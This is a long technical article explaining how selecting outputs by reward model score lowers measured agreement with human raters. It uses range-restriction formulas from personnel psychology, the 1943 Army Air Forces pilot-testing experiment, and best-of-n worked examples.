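# Why reward model accuracy measured on typical outputs overstates accuracy on selected outputs

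## Reward models, selection and what an accuracy figure measures

A reward model gives an output, usually a language model's answer to a prompt, a numerical score that predicts how people would judge it. AI developers use these scores to choose among candidate answers, filter data and train language models when asking people each time would be too slow or expensive. They first check the reward model against human raters, usually by measuring its accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer people prefer.

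A reward model's accuracy figure mostly comes from ordinary outputs. Developers then use the model to find unusually good outputs, and its agreement with human raters tends to be lower among those it scores highest. Personnel psychologists have studied the same pattern for more than a century. A test that predicts job performance well among all applicants correlates only weakly with performance among those hired. This is partly because the employer has already rejected the low scorers, so the scores of the people who remain vary less.

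### Training a reward model, and using it

Reward models are trained on a large set of human comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk with language models at the AI company Anthropic. At every turn, the workers saw two replies and chose the more helpful one.

To turn such choices into scores, a developer usually takes a language model, adds a small final layer that outputs a single number, and fits the whole to the recorded choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link between numbers and choices. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

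P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, that constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and a score of 3 on a cooking question need not mean the same thing as a score of 3 on a legal question.

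The simpler of the two main uses is best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs for one prompt, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. A common choice of n is sixteen, which Bai and colleagues mostly used when they gathered data this way. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also used it in *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark for reward models. The other use is training against the score, in which an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

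Typical outputs are drawn at random from a model, before any choice by score, while selected outputs are those kept because they scored high. With best-of-16, only one of every sixteen typical outputs reaches a user.

### Pairwise accuracy and correlation

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model orders as human raters do. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Some benchmarks use a harder format, in which one good answer has to outscore several worse ones. *RMGAP* (2026) reports this as best-of-N accuracy alongside the pairwise figure, and calls it stricter because the model fails the whole item if even one worse answer outscores the good one. Most of Malik and colleagues' benchmark sets one right answer against three wrong ones, so guessing gives only 25 per cent. Figures from the two formats are therefore not comparable, even for the same reward model.

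Psychologists summarise agreement differently. They take the correlation between the test score and the criterion, their word for whatever the test is meant to predict (here, the human rating), and call that correlation the test's validity in a stated population. To carry their results over to reward models one needs a way of converting a correlation into a pairwise accuracy. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived one for the case in which score and rating jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ:

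pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Subtracting one output's score and rating from another's gives two differences that are also jointly normal, with mean zero and the same correlation ρ. The reward model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the two differences have the same sign. If the differences are plotted on axes chosen so that the cloud of points is round, the points with matching signs fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ). Dividing the wedges' combined angle by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

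A correlation of 0.6 thus corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 70 per cent. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, a teaching note on Dunlap's result, illustrates the conversion with Karl Pearson's data on the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40. If one father is taller than another, the chance that his son is also taller than the other's son is 63 per cent. An accuracy of 80 per cent requires a correlation of 0.8, and 90 per cent requires 0.95.

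The formula is an approximation because real scores and ratings are only roughly normal, and ratings on a five-point scale produce many ties. For best-of-n, it requires the correlation among answers to the same prompt, because scores on different prompts may have different baselines.

### The same scorer on two sets of answers

A reward model's accuracy depends on both the model and the population of outputs it is measured on. An example with ten invented answers to one prompt shows this. Suppose human raters have rated each answer from 1 to 12, and two reward models, A and B, have scored all ten. The models give the same scores to the five answers in the upper half and differ only in how they score the other five.

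| Score | Human rating of the answer with that score, model A | Human rating of the answer with that score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |

Ten answers make 45 pairs. Model A orders 34 of them as the raters do, an accuracy of 76 per cent. Its scores correlate with the ratings at 0.72, and Dunlap's formula also gives an accuracy of 76 per cent for that correlation. The five highest-scoring answers make ten pairs, and Model A orders five of these as the raters do. Among these answers, its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the same as random guessing, and the correlation falls to 0.14.

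Yet model A does no worse in the upper half than in the lower half. Its scores miss the ratings by 3, 0, 3, 2 and 2 points in each half, and its accuracy within each half is 50 per cent. Its overall accuracy is higher because it correctly orders 24 of the 25 pairs that contain one answer from each half. Selection removes all of those pairs. The selection still worked, since the five answers kept have an average rating of 9, against 6.5 for all ten.

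Model B has an accuracy of 87 per cent on all ten answers and, again, 50 per cent on the top five. But it orders the lower half perfectly and never misses a rating there by more than a point, so its scores do follow the ratings less closely at the top. A developer who knew only the overall and top-half accuracies would see a large drop for both models and could not tell that they differ in this way.

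The Bradley–Terry formula also implies that a reward model is less accurate on outputs with similar scores, even if its probabilities are exactly right. Such a model's accuracy on pairs with a positive score gap of d is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), and its accuracy on a set of pairs is the average of that quantity over the gaps in the set. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against score gap and found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed this curve very closely. In the table, the average gap is 3.7 points among all ten answers and 2 among the top five.

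Benchmarks compare answers to the same prompt, but a developer who filters a training set picks the highest-scoring answers from a pool covering many prompts. That selection also depends on comparisons between answers to different prompts, which the benchmarks don't test. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained otherwise matched small reward models with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At the larger of two sizes, the version without the term had higher same-prompt accuracy, 76.1 per cent against 75.3. But when each version kept the top 30 per cent of a pool of answers to 1,123 prompts, the answers kept by the version without the term had an average rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

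Ordinary accuracy is still useful for choosing between reward models. Malik and colleagues tested 113 of them with best-of-16 on seven sets of tasks, and a reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked. This is good evidence that reward models with higher benchmark scores generally select better answers, but it doesn't give the accuracy of any one reward model among the answers it would pick. Benchmark accuracy can also rank reward models incorrectly. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), on reward models for images and text, reports that retraining on checked outputs of the model in use improved the selection of captions but lowered benchmark accuracy. The correlation is weaker when the reward model's score is used for training. Malik and colleagues found that results levelled off across a wide range of benchmark scores, and *When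 Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites several studies in which accuracy often correlated poorly with the trained model's performance.

### Applicants and hires

In the psychologists' version of the problem, the applicants correspond to typical outputs and the people hired to selected ones. The entrance test corresponds to the reward model, and a supervisor's later assessment of the work corresponds to the human rating. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, define range restriction as a smaller standard deviation of test scores among the people in a validity study than in the applicant pool the employer means to test. Validity is lower in such a sample.

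Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, simulate 5,000 people whose test scores and job performance correlate at 0.60. Among the half with the higher test scores, the correlation is 0.398, even though the simulation applies the same rule to everyone. Pairwise accuracy falls from 70 per cent to about 63 per cent.

The two fields face opposite practical problems. Psychologists want to know a test's validity among all applicants, because that is the group employers test. Dunbar and Linn note that the ideal would be to estimate it from a random sample of applicants. But nobody can assess the job performance of people who were never hired, so psychologists usually have data only on those who were hired and stayed long enough to be assessed. They start from a low figure and correct it upwards.

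A reward model developer usually starts with the accuracy on typical outputs, which is the higher figure. Typical outputs are easy to sample, and a benchmark built from them can be used for years. But the developer wants to know the accuracy on selected outputs, where the reward model has to make finer distinctions. Going from best-of-16 to best-of-64, or further training a model whose answers already score well, helps only to the extent that the reward model can tell a very good answer from a good one. The same mathematics applies, except that the accuracy on typical outputs is now the known figure and the accuracy on selected outputs is the unknown one.

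The developer has a large advantage over the employer because rejected answers still exist, and human raters can judge them as easily as the winner. Any gap in a reward model's validation is there because nobody paid for the ratings. But training against a reward model's score produces a new population of outputs each time, whereas an entrance test doesn't change the people who apply.

Bai and colleagues measured accuracy on comparisons in which both answers scored above a threshold, and found that it fell as they raised the threshold. They said this result combines three effects. Telling more sophisticated answers apart may take greater ability, the training data held fewer very good answers to learn from, and two answers that both score high have similar scores, which makes them harder to distinguish than a random pair. The third effect is the arithmetic one shown by model A in the table,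 and it would appear even if the reward model were as good at the top as anywhere else. The first two are a real decline like model B's, in which the link between score and human rating weakens. Anyone who uses a reward model to select outputs therefore needs to know both how much lower agreement is among the selected outputs and how much of the drop occurs because the reward model is worse there.

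## How selection lowers a correlation when the reward model is unchanged

In 1943 the US Army Air Forces sent about 1,300 men into pilot training regardless of their entrance test scores, to learn how well the tests predicted success among all applicants. The results include the correlation between test scores and outcomes both for the whole group and for the men who would have met the stricter entry standards used at the end of the war.

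### The Army Air Forces experiment

From January 1942 the air forces chose aircrew in two stages. Applicants first sat a written Qualifying Examination, which between a quarter and a half failed, depending on the period. Those who passed took a longer set of written and apparatus tests. Psychologists combined the results into a score from 1 to 9, called a stanine, for each kind of aircrew job. The minimum stanine rose during the war, and by June 1945 a pilot trainee needed at least 7, according to the Army Air Forces' *Stanines*, a booklet on the testing programme.

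Because of this screening, the psychologists had no record of how the low scorers would have done. They had formulas for estimating it, but they also wanted an experiment. The psychologist Robert Thorndike gives two reasons in a chapter of DuBois's *The Classification Program* (1947): actual results would convince laymen more than calculations could, and a statistician ought to check the formulas' assumptions against real trainees.

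Between August and October 1943, examining boards around the country offered applicants a chance to skip a preliminary college course and start flying sooner. The boards accepted volunteers regardless of their score on the Qualifying Examination and rejected men only for age, health or a criminal record. The recruits still took all the tests and trained alongside ordinary cadets, but their service records omitted their stanine scores so that these could not influence instructors. Men who volunteer for a faster route may differ from other applicants, though 42 per cent of these recruits failed the Qualifying Examination, which is within the usual range.

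About 20 per cent of the 1,311 recruits graduated as pilots. None of the 150 men with a pilot stanine of 1 graduated, and only 16 of the 291 with a stanine of 2 or 3 did. Of the 98 men whose stanine was 8 or 9, including a credit for earlier flying experience, only 15 left training because of poor flying, fear or their own request. Across the full range of applicants, the stanine predicted success in training very well.

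In *Problems and Techniques* (1947), Thorndike compared the correlations in the whole group with those among the men who had passed the Qualifying Examination and reached a pilot stanine of 7. That standard excluded about 87 per cent of the group. Because trainees either passed or failed, he used a biserial correlation, which treats passing as exceeding a cut-off on a continuous underlying skill.

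| Predictor | Correlation with success, all 1,036 men | Correlation with success, 136 men who met the later standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General Information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical Principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex Coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger Dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

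Thorndike warned that 136 men are too few for the exact values to mean much. But all seven correlations fell, most of them sharply, even though the men in the last column had the same tests and training as everyone else. A psychologist who saw only that column might have discarded the stanine, which had the highest correlation of the seven in the whole group.

### Deriving the drop

The size of such a drop follows from two assumptions about how scores and ratings are related. For typical outputs to one prompt, let ρ be the correlation between the reward model's score and the human rating, both measured in standard deviations from their averages.

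The first assumption is that the average rating rises with the score in a straight line. Outputs with a score of x then have an average rating of ρx. The second is that ratings scatter equally widely around this line at every score, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.6, the expected rating rises by 0.6 for each extra standard deviation of score, and the standard deviation around the line is 0.8.

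Suppose a developer selects outputs by score alone. This changes how many outputs remain at each score but not the distribution of ratings at each score, because the developer never saw the ratings. The outputs that remain at score x still have an average rating of ρx and a scatter of √(1 − ρ²). When Dunbar and Linn removed everyone in the lower half of the test scores from their simulation, the regression line stayed the same.

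Selection does change the spread of the scores. The spread ratio u is the standard deviation of scores among the selected outputs divided by that among typical outputs. Jane's textbook chapter *Direct Selection* gives the example of IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 in the general population. If members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, had a standard deviation of 5, u would be 0.33.

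Among the selected outputs, the score has variance u². The ratings have two sources of variance. One is the part that follows the score along the line, ρ²u², and the other is the scatter, 1 − ρ². The covariance of score and rating is the slope times the variance of the score, or ρu². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation among selected outputs, r′:

r′ = ρu² / (u × √(ρ²u² + 1 − ρ²)) = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

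The same result can be rearranged into a form that is easier to read:

r′ / √(1 − r′²) = u × ρ / √(1 − ρ²).

The fraction ρ / √(1 − ρ²) is the spread of ratings along the line divided by the scatter around it. Selection multiplies this ratio by u. If u is 1, the correlation stays the same. As the selected outputs' scores get closer together, u approaches 0 and so does the correlation. The exception is a perfect reward model, with ρ equal to 1, which keeps a correlation of 1 however narrow the range of scores, because there is no scatter around the line.

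Karl Pearson published the underlying formulas in 1903 for normally distributed variables. The derivation above assumes only a linear relationship with constant scatter around the line, not normality, and so does a later, more general version that Thorndike describes. Psychologists usually solve the equation for ρ instead of r′.

The formula's predictions are close to the actual values in two cases where both correlations are known. For the top half in Dunbar and Linn's simulation, u is about 0.60 and the formula gives 0.41, while the simulated correlation is 0.398. Jane uses real data from 668 people who took two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. The two scores correlate at 0.66. Among people who scored above 1,200 on the SAT, u is 0.51, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41, and the actual correlation is 0.43.

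The pilots are a harder test of the formula. The pilot stanine had a standard deviation of 2.04 in the experimental group and about 0.70 among the men with a stanine of 7 or more, the latter calculated from the distribution that DuBois prints. So u is about 0.34, and a correlation of 0.64 should fall to 0.27 under the formula. Thorndike found 0.18. With 136 men, the standard error of such a correlation is at least 0.08, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The stanine may have been somewhat worse at separating the best candidates, but the smaller spread of scores is enough to explain most of the fall from 0.64.

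### Best-of-16 as a running example

Suppose a reward model's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.6 among typical answers to one prompt, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 70 per cent. A developer runs best-of-16 on that prompt hundreds of times, with new draws each time, and collects the winners. Among these winners, the correlation between score and rating is lower than 0.6, even though the reward model is unchanged.

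This requires the average and the spread of the winning scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the winner among n draws is

n × ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

which is the case for the largest draw of a general formula given by Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*. Here φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of draws that fall below x. The integral adds up every score the winner could have, weighted by the chance that one draw lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it. The factor n is there because any of the draws could be the winner. Putting x² in place of x gives the average squared score, and subtracting the square of the mean from that gives the variance.

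For sixteen draws, the mean winning score is 1.77 standard deviations above the typical average and the variance is about 0.295. The spread ratio u is the square root of that, 0.54. The restriction formula then gives

r′ = 0.6 × 0.543 / √(0.64 + 0.36 × 0.295) = 0.38.

This correlation corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 62 per cent by Dunlap's conversion, which is slightly approximate here because winning scores are not exactly normal. The mean human rating of the winners is 0.6 × 1.77, or 1.06, standard deviations above that of typical answers.

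| Draws per winner (n) | Mean score of winners | Spread ratio u | Correlation among winners | Pairwise accuracy among winners | Mean human rating of winners | Chance that raters prefer a winner to a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 70% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 65% | 0.62 | 68% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 62% | 1.06 | 79% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 60% | 1.41 | 86% |

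Every row describes the same reward model, with the same slope and scatter. A developer who measured 62 per cent accuracy on rated best-of-16 winners would therefore have no evidence that the reward model is worse on high-scoring outputs. An accuracy of 55 per cent would be evidence of that, given enough ratings.

Much of the accuracy loss comes from the first few draws, because the spread of winning scores shrinks more slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from 1 draw to 4 lowers accuracy by about 5 points, while going from 16 to 64 lowers it by about 2.

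The spread ratio depends on the selection method as well as the share of outputs kept. Suppose the developer pools thousands of answers to the prompt and keeps the top sixteenth. The share is the same as in best-of-16, but u is only 0.38, the correlation falls to 0.28 and accuracy falls to 59 per cent. Best-of-16 winners vary more because every batch contributes one, even if all sixteen answers are poor, whereas a cut-off in a large pool excludes poor answers.

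u is easy to measure because it requires only scores, not human ratings. But if the developer keeps a single winner for each of 500 prompts, the standard deviation of those 500 scores also reflects the prompts' different baselines. The developer can avoid this by drawing several batches for each prompt and measuring the spread of scores within each prompt.

### Better answers, lower agreement

The answers improve even as the correlation between score and rating falls. Selection raises the average rating by picking winners from further up the line, and it lowers the correlation because those winners are spread over less of the line.

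Best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations, which, at a slope of 0.6, raises the average human rating by 1.06. It also brings the winners' scores closer together. Two typical answers differ in score by 1.13 on average, and two winners by only about 0.61. The expected rating difference is therefore about 0.68 between two typical answers and about 0.37 between two winners. In both cases, the actual rating difference varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1.13, so the answer with the higher score more often has the lower rating when both answers are winners.

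The winners still vary considerably in quality, with a standard deviation in ratings of 0.86, compared with 1 among typical answers. But the score accounts for only 14 per cent of the variance in ratings among winners, against 36 per cent among typical answers. Most of the variation among winners comes from factors the reward model doesn't measure, and selecting on its score barely reduces the variation they cause.

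Screening also helped with the pilots, even though it lowers the correlation among those who get through. West Point cadets could train as pilots without meeting a minimum stanine, and in one class 30.2 per cent failed the first stage of flying. Among those in the class with a stanine of at least 6, the standard for other cadets at the time, 21.7 per cent failed. The Army Air Forces reported that the stanine still separated better from poorer pilots in the training after graduation, even though everyone in that group had passed every earlier stage.

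### Which decisions depend on which figure

A developer might conclude that the lower correlation among selected answers is harmless, because the reward model has not become worse and the answers are better.

The correlation among typical outputs, ρ, is the right one to use when choosing among fresh draws, because the expected gain from best-of-n is ρ times the winner's mean score. Using the winners' correlation of 0.38 instead would predict a gain of 0.67 from best-of-16, but the true gain is 1.06. The same ρ is also the right figure for deciding whether a larger n is worthwhile. If the average rating rises linearly with the score, going from 16 draws to 64 adds 0.35 to the average rating. If the line flattens at high scores, the gain is smaller, and a correlation measured on typical outputs may not show that.

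Thorndike wanted the unscreened figure for the same reason, since the air forces had to decide about every man who took the tests.

Two reward models for best-of-n should also be compared on typical outputs. With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the gain from best-of-16 would be 0.88. Comparing the two on outputs that one of them has already selected can reverse their order. Dunbar and Linn give an example of two tests that correlate with job performance at 0.50 and 0.45, and with each other at 0.50. Among people in the top half on the better test, its correlation with performance falls to 0.33 and the other test's to 0.35. Among the top 5 per cent, the correlations are 0.21 and 0.30. The better test's correlation falls further because selecting on that test narrows its scores much more than the other test's. The same thing happened to the pilot stanine, which was the best predictor in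 the whole group but fell behind both Instrument Comprehension and General Information among the men it had helped to choose. Testing a new reward model against the current one on winners picked by the current one therefore gives the new one an unfair advantage.

The drop does matter when the choice is between outputs that have already been selected. Suppose a developer uses the reward model to rank several best-of-16 winners for the same prompt, perhaps to pick a few as model answers. A developer who relied on the benchmark accuracy of 70 per cent would expect the wrong order in 30 of every 100 pairs, but the actual number is about 38.

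Filtering again with the same score has a similar problem. If the developer takes sixteen winners and keeps the one with the highest score, the result is the same as best-of-256. The average rating rises from 1.06 to 1.70, a gain of 0.64 for sixteen times as many draws. If people could rate the sixteen winners without error, keeping their favourite would add about 1.5. The actual gain would be smaller, because real ratings contain error and raters agree less about good answers. Still, the first round has already used much of the information in the reward model's score, so a source not used in that round can add more.

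If a developer trains two models against the same reward model and then counts how often that reward model scores one model's answer above the other's, the comparison is between selected outputs, because both models already produce outputs that score high. This is the least obvious case of selection, because each model produces only one answer per prompt.

Best-of-16 and best-of-64 can stand in for two such models. In a combined batch of 16 draws and 64 draws, each of the 80 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the best-of-64 answer outscores the best-of-16 answer 80 per cent of the time. Human raters would prefer it only 61 per cent of the time. The score and the raters differ by a similar amount for a best-of-16 answer against a fresh draw. The score favours the best-of-16 answer in 94 per cent of comparisons, and raters favour it in 79 per cent.

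The average scores are a better guide than the share of wins. The two sets of winners differ by 0.58 in mean score, and multiplying that by the slope of 0.6 gives the correct difference in mean rating, 0.35. This works only if both models' outputs lie around the same line as typical outputs. Best-of-n always meets this condition when the line is straight, because it picks from the typical outputs themselves. Training may not meet it, so a developer comparing two tuned models needs human ratings of those models' own outputs to know which one people prefer.

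## The Thorndike corrections and the selection each assumes

Personnel psychologists usually apply the restriction formula in reverse, from the people selected back to all applicants, and call this a correction for range restriction. They use several corrections because selection can act on the test score, job performance or something else, and each case needs its own formula. The choice of formula matters just as much for reward models. With the wrong one, a developer can conclude that a reward model is less accurate among its top answers when it isn't, or miss a real decline.

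### From natural selection to hiring

Pearson worked out the first corrections in 1903 while studying evolution. If short-legged animals die young more often, leg length varies less among the survivors, and its correlation with other measurements changes. Pearson calculated this change for two variables and for three, where selection on one alters the correlation between the other two.

In 1943 the statistician Derrick Lawley extended the result to any number of selection variables and showed that it doesn't require the normal distributions Pearson had assumed. Held and Foley (1994) explain in *Explanations for Accuracy of the General Multivariate Formulas* that a correction for one selection variable needs only the two assumptions behind the restriction formula, a linear relationship and equal scatter around the line. With several selection variables, the errors in predicting the remaining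 variables must also have the same covariances at all values of the selection variables.

Lawley's correction works with variances and covariances. Let S be the table of variances and covariances of the selection variables in the full group, and S′ the same table among those selected. Let V and V′ be the corresponding tables for the other variables, and let B hold the slopes for predicting the other variables from the selection variables. Then

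V = V′ + B (S − S′) Bᵀ,

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. Selection leaves the slopes and the scatter around the predictions alone, so any difference between V and V′ must come from the changed spread of the selection variables. The second term restores that difference.

Thorndike, who had compared the screened and unscreened pilots, presented the corrections to practitioners as three cases in his 1949 textbook *Personnel Selection*. Psychologists still cite the cases by number, though the labels vary. Held and Foley cite one book that calls Thorndike's Case 2 "Case 1" and a later book by Thorndike that calls it "Case A".

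### What each case requires

| Case | What the selection acts on | What one must know, besides the correlation among the selected | Example with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of the two variables | The spread of the other variable, before and after selection | People keep the answers they like best, and the reward model scores all of them |
| 2 | One of the two variables | The spread of that same variable, before and after selection | Best-of-n by the reward model under test |
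| 3 | A third variable | The spread of the third variable, before and after selection, and its correlation with each of the other two among the selected | Filtering by a different reward model |

All three cases assume straight-line relationships and equal scatter, with the selection variable as the predictor.

Employers seldom use Case 1. If they select on a test, they would have to know how widely job performance varies among all applicants, including those they never hired. But Case 1 fits a dataset from which people have removed the answers they disliked. The selection then acts on the human rating, and the developer may have no record of the rejected answers' ratings, but the reward model can still score them. If w is the standard deviation of scores among the kept answers divided by that among all answers, and r′ is the correlation among the kept answers, the correlation among all answers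 is

ρ = √(1 − w²(1 − r′²)).

In Dunbar and Linn's simulation, the correlation between test scores and job performance fell from 0.60 to 0.412 when they kept only the better-performing half. The spread of test scores should shrink to 0.88 of its original value, and given 0.412 and 0.88, the formula returns the original 0.60. Selection on performance also flattens the line for predicting performance from test scores and raises its intercept. A developer who plots ratings against reward model scores for answers that people have already approved will therefore see a flatter line, even if the reward model is no worse on good answers.

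Case 2 is by far the most widely used correction. It is the restriction formula solved for ρ:

ρ = r′ / √(r′² + u²(1 − r′²)).

In the best-of-16 example, the winners' scores correlate with their ratings at 0.38, and the spread ratio u is 0.543. The corrected correlation is 0.38 / √(0.38² + 0.543² × (1 − 0.38²)) ≈ 0.60, which matches the original. Best-of-n meets the selection assumption, even though it has no fixed cut-off, because whether an answer wins depends only on how its score compares with the others in its batch.

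A reward model developer will more often use Case 2 in the forward direction. The developer measures the correlation among typical outputs, calculates u from the scores of the selected outputs, and uses both to predict the correlation among the selected outputs. The developer can then check the prediction against human ratings of those outputs.

Sampling error is less of a problem when the correction runs forward, from typical outputs to winners. Dunbar and Linn calculate the standard error of the reverse correction for a sample of 100 selected people and a corrected correlation of 0.5. If selection has halved the spread of scores, the standard error is 0.092 before correction and 0.135 after, a loss of precision equivalent to discarding more than half the sample. In the best-of-16 example, a small error in the correlation grows by about a fifth when correcting from winners to typical outputs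 and shrinks by about a sixth when correcting from typical outputs to winners.

### Selection by another reward model

Employers rarely use direct selection, which means selecting on the test under study alone (Le and Schmidt, 2006, *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*). They usually select on something related to the test, such as an interview or an overall impression, which psychologists call indirect selection.

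Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, compare selection on a test with selection on a third variable, when the test, performance and the third variable all correlate with one another at 0.50. If an employer keeps only people who score above the mean on the test, the test's correlation with performance falls to 0.33. If the employer applies the same cutoff to the third variable instead, the correlation falls only to 0.41.

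The second figure comes from the Case 3 formula, which works in both directions. Take the group for which data exist, and let r be the correlation between score and rating, a the correlation between score and selection variable, and b the correlation between rating and selection variable. Divide the selection variable's standard deviation in the other group by its standard deviation in this one, square the result and subtract 1 to get c. The correlation between score and rating in the other group is then

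(r + abc) / √((1 + a²c)(1 + b²c)).

Keeping the top half of a normal distribution reduces its standard deviation to 0.603 of its original value, so c is 0.603² − 1, or −0.64, when going from everyone to the selected group. With all three correlations at 0.50, the formula gives 0.34 / 0.84, or 0.41. If the selection variable is the score itself, a is 1, b equals r, and the formula reduces to Case 2.

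Suppose a developer runs best-of-16 with an old reward model and wants to know how well a new one does among the winning answers. Among typical answers, each model's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.6, and the two models' scores correlate with each other at 0.8. Among the winners, the old model's correlation with human ratings falls to 0.38, as before, and the new model's falls to 0.41 by the Case 3 formula.

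Applying Case 2 to the narrowing of the new reward model's scores overstates the model's accuracy among the winners. Jane's chapter *Indirect Selection* gives the formula for this narrowing. If the selection variable has a spread ratio of u and correlates with the score at a, the score's spread ratio is √(1 − a² + a²u²). For the new reward model this is 0.74, and Case 2 then predicts a correlation of 0.49 among the winners. That corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 66 per cent, but the actual figure would be 63 per cent. The developer might blame the new reward model for the three-point shortfall, which comes from using the wrong formula.

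The shortcut fails because the old model's scores contain information about the ratings that the new model's scores lack, so selection has narrowed the ratings in a way that the new scores don't fully reflect. If the old model were related to the ratings only through what it shares with the new one, its correlation with them would be 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the shortcut would be exact. *Indirect Selection* simulates a case in which the selection variable correlates with the score at 0.80, and the score with the outcome at 0.50. The correlation between score and outcome falls to 0.42 when selection affects the outcome only through the score, and to 0.25 when the selection variable also correlates with the outcome at 0.80.

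The same mistake gives too low an estimate when the correction goes from the selected group back to the full group. Dunbar and Linn simulate a test that correlates at 0.90 with the variable the employer selects on, and both correlate with performance at 0.60. Among the top half on the selection variable, the test's correlation with performance is 0.414. Case 3 corrects this to 0.590, but Case 2 only to 0.540.

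Le and Schmidt point out that employers can seldom use Case 3, because nobody has scored the recommendation letters and private judgements that decided who got the job. Psychologists have other methods that need no scores on the selection variable but make assumptions about how selection works. The method Le and Schmidt tested assumes that selection affects performance only through whatever the test measures. In their simulations it was more accurate than Case 2 even when that assumption was false. *Indirect Selection* applies two such methods to the American admissions tests. Among people with a verbal SAT score above 600, the correlation between the maths SAT and the ACT is 0.49, compared with 0.61 in the full sample. A correction that assumes all the restriction passes through the maths score gives 0.57, and one that allows for a separate effect on the ACT gives 0.69.

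A developer who filters answers with another reward model doesn't need these methods, because the developer has saved that model's scores for both the rejected and the kept answers, or can recompute them.

### Selection by people and scores together

Sackett and colleagues note that when an employer hires on a test, job performance can't be part of the basis for selection, because nobody has observed it yet. But selection can be based on two tests together, and then the correlation between them changes far more than in the previous examples.

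Sackett and colleagues simulate two tests that correlate at 0.50 and keep the half of applicants with the highest total score. Among those selected, the correlation drops to 0.05. If the tests are uncorrelated among all applicants, the correlation among those selected is −0.47. Someone with a low score on one test can reach a high total only by scoring very high on the other, so the selected group contains many people who are strong on one and weak on the other. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1971 that such selection can reverse the sign of a correlation.

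For reward models, the human rating can be part of the selection. A team might build a training set by adding each answer's human rating to its reward model score, both in standard deviations, and keeping the answers with the highest totals. If k is the fraction by which selection reduces the variance of the total, the correlation between score and rating among the kept answers is

(ρ − k(1 + ρ)/2) / (1 − k(1 + ρ)/2).

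Keeping the top tenth of a normal distribution reduces its variance by 83 per cent. If ρ is 0.5 before selection, the correlation among the kept answers is about −0.33. Pairwise accuracy on them is about 39 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss, although the reward model has not changed. At this ρ, the correlation is negative whenever the team keeps less than about 44 per cent of the answers.

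The effect depends heavily on how the team combines the two judgements. Sackett and colleagues found that it is greatest when both parts have equal weight, which lowered the correlation from 0.50 to 0.05. The correlation fell to 0.13 when one test counted three times as much as the other, and to 0.25 when it counted ten times as much. Selecting in two steps, so that a high score on one test could not make up for a low score on the other, had a much milder effect. When they removed the bottom quarter on the first test and then the bottom third of the remainder on the second, half the applicants were left, as before, but the correlation was 0.35.

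Case 2 also works well for the two-step procedure, correcting 0.35 to 0.48. It barely helps when selection is on the sum, correcting 0.05 only to 0.07. The right correction there uses the sum as the selection variable and recovers 0.50.

The same thing happened in real admissions data. Belgian medical and dental schools admitted about 30 per cent of candidates on a total that included a science test and a cognitive ability test. Among the 1,787 students who enrolled, the two tests correlated at only 0.13, which is surprisingly low for such tests. Because Sackett and colleagues had the totals, they could apply the multivariate formula, which gave a corrected correlation of 0.46, whereas Case 2 would have given 0.16.

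A developer can therefore learn little about a reward model from its accuracy on data that people curated with the help of scores, unless the developer knows how they did it. If the team kept the ratings of the rejected answers, the developer can measure the correlation on the whole pool without a correction. No formula can recover that correlation if the only record is a note that staff chose "the best examples".

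### When the assumptions fail

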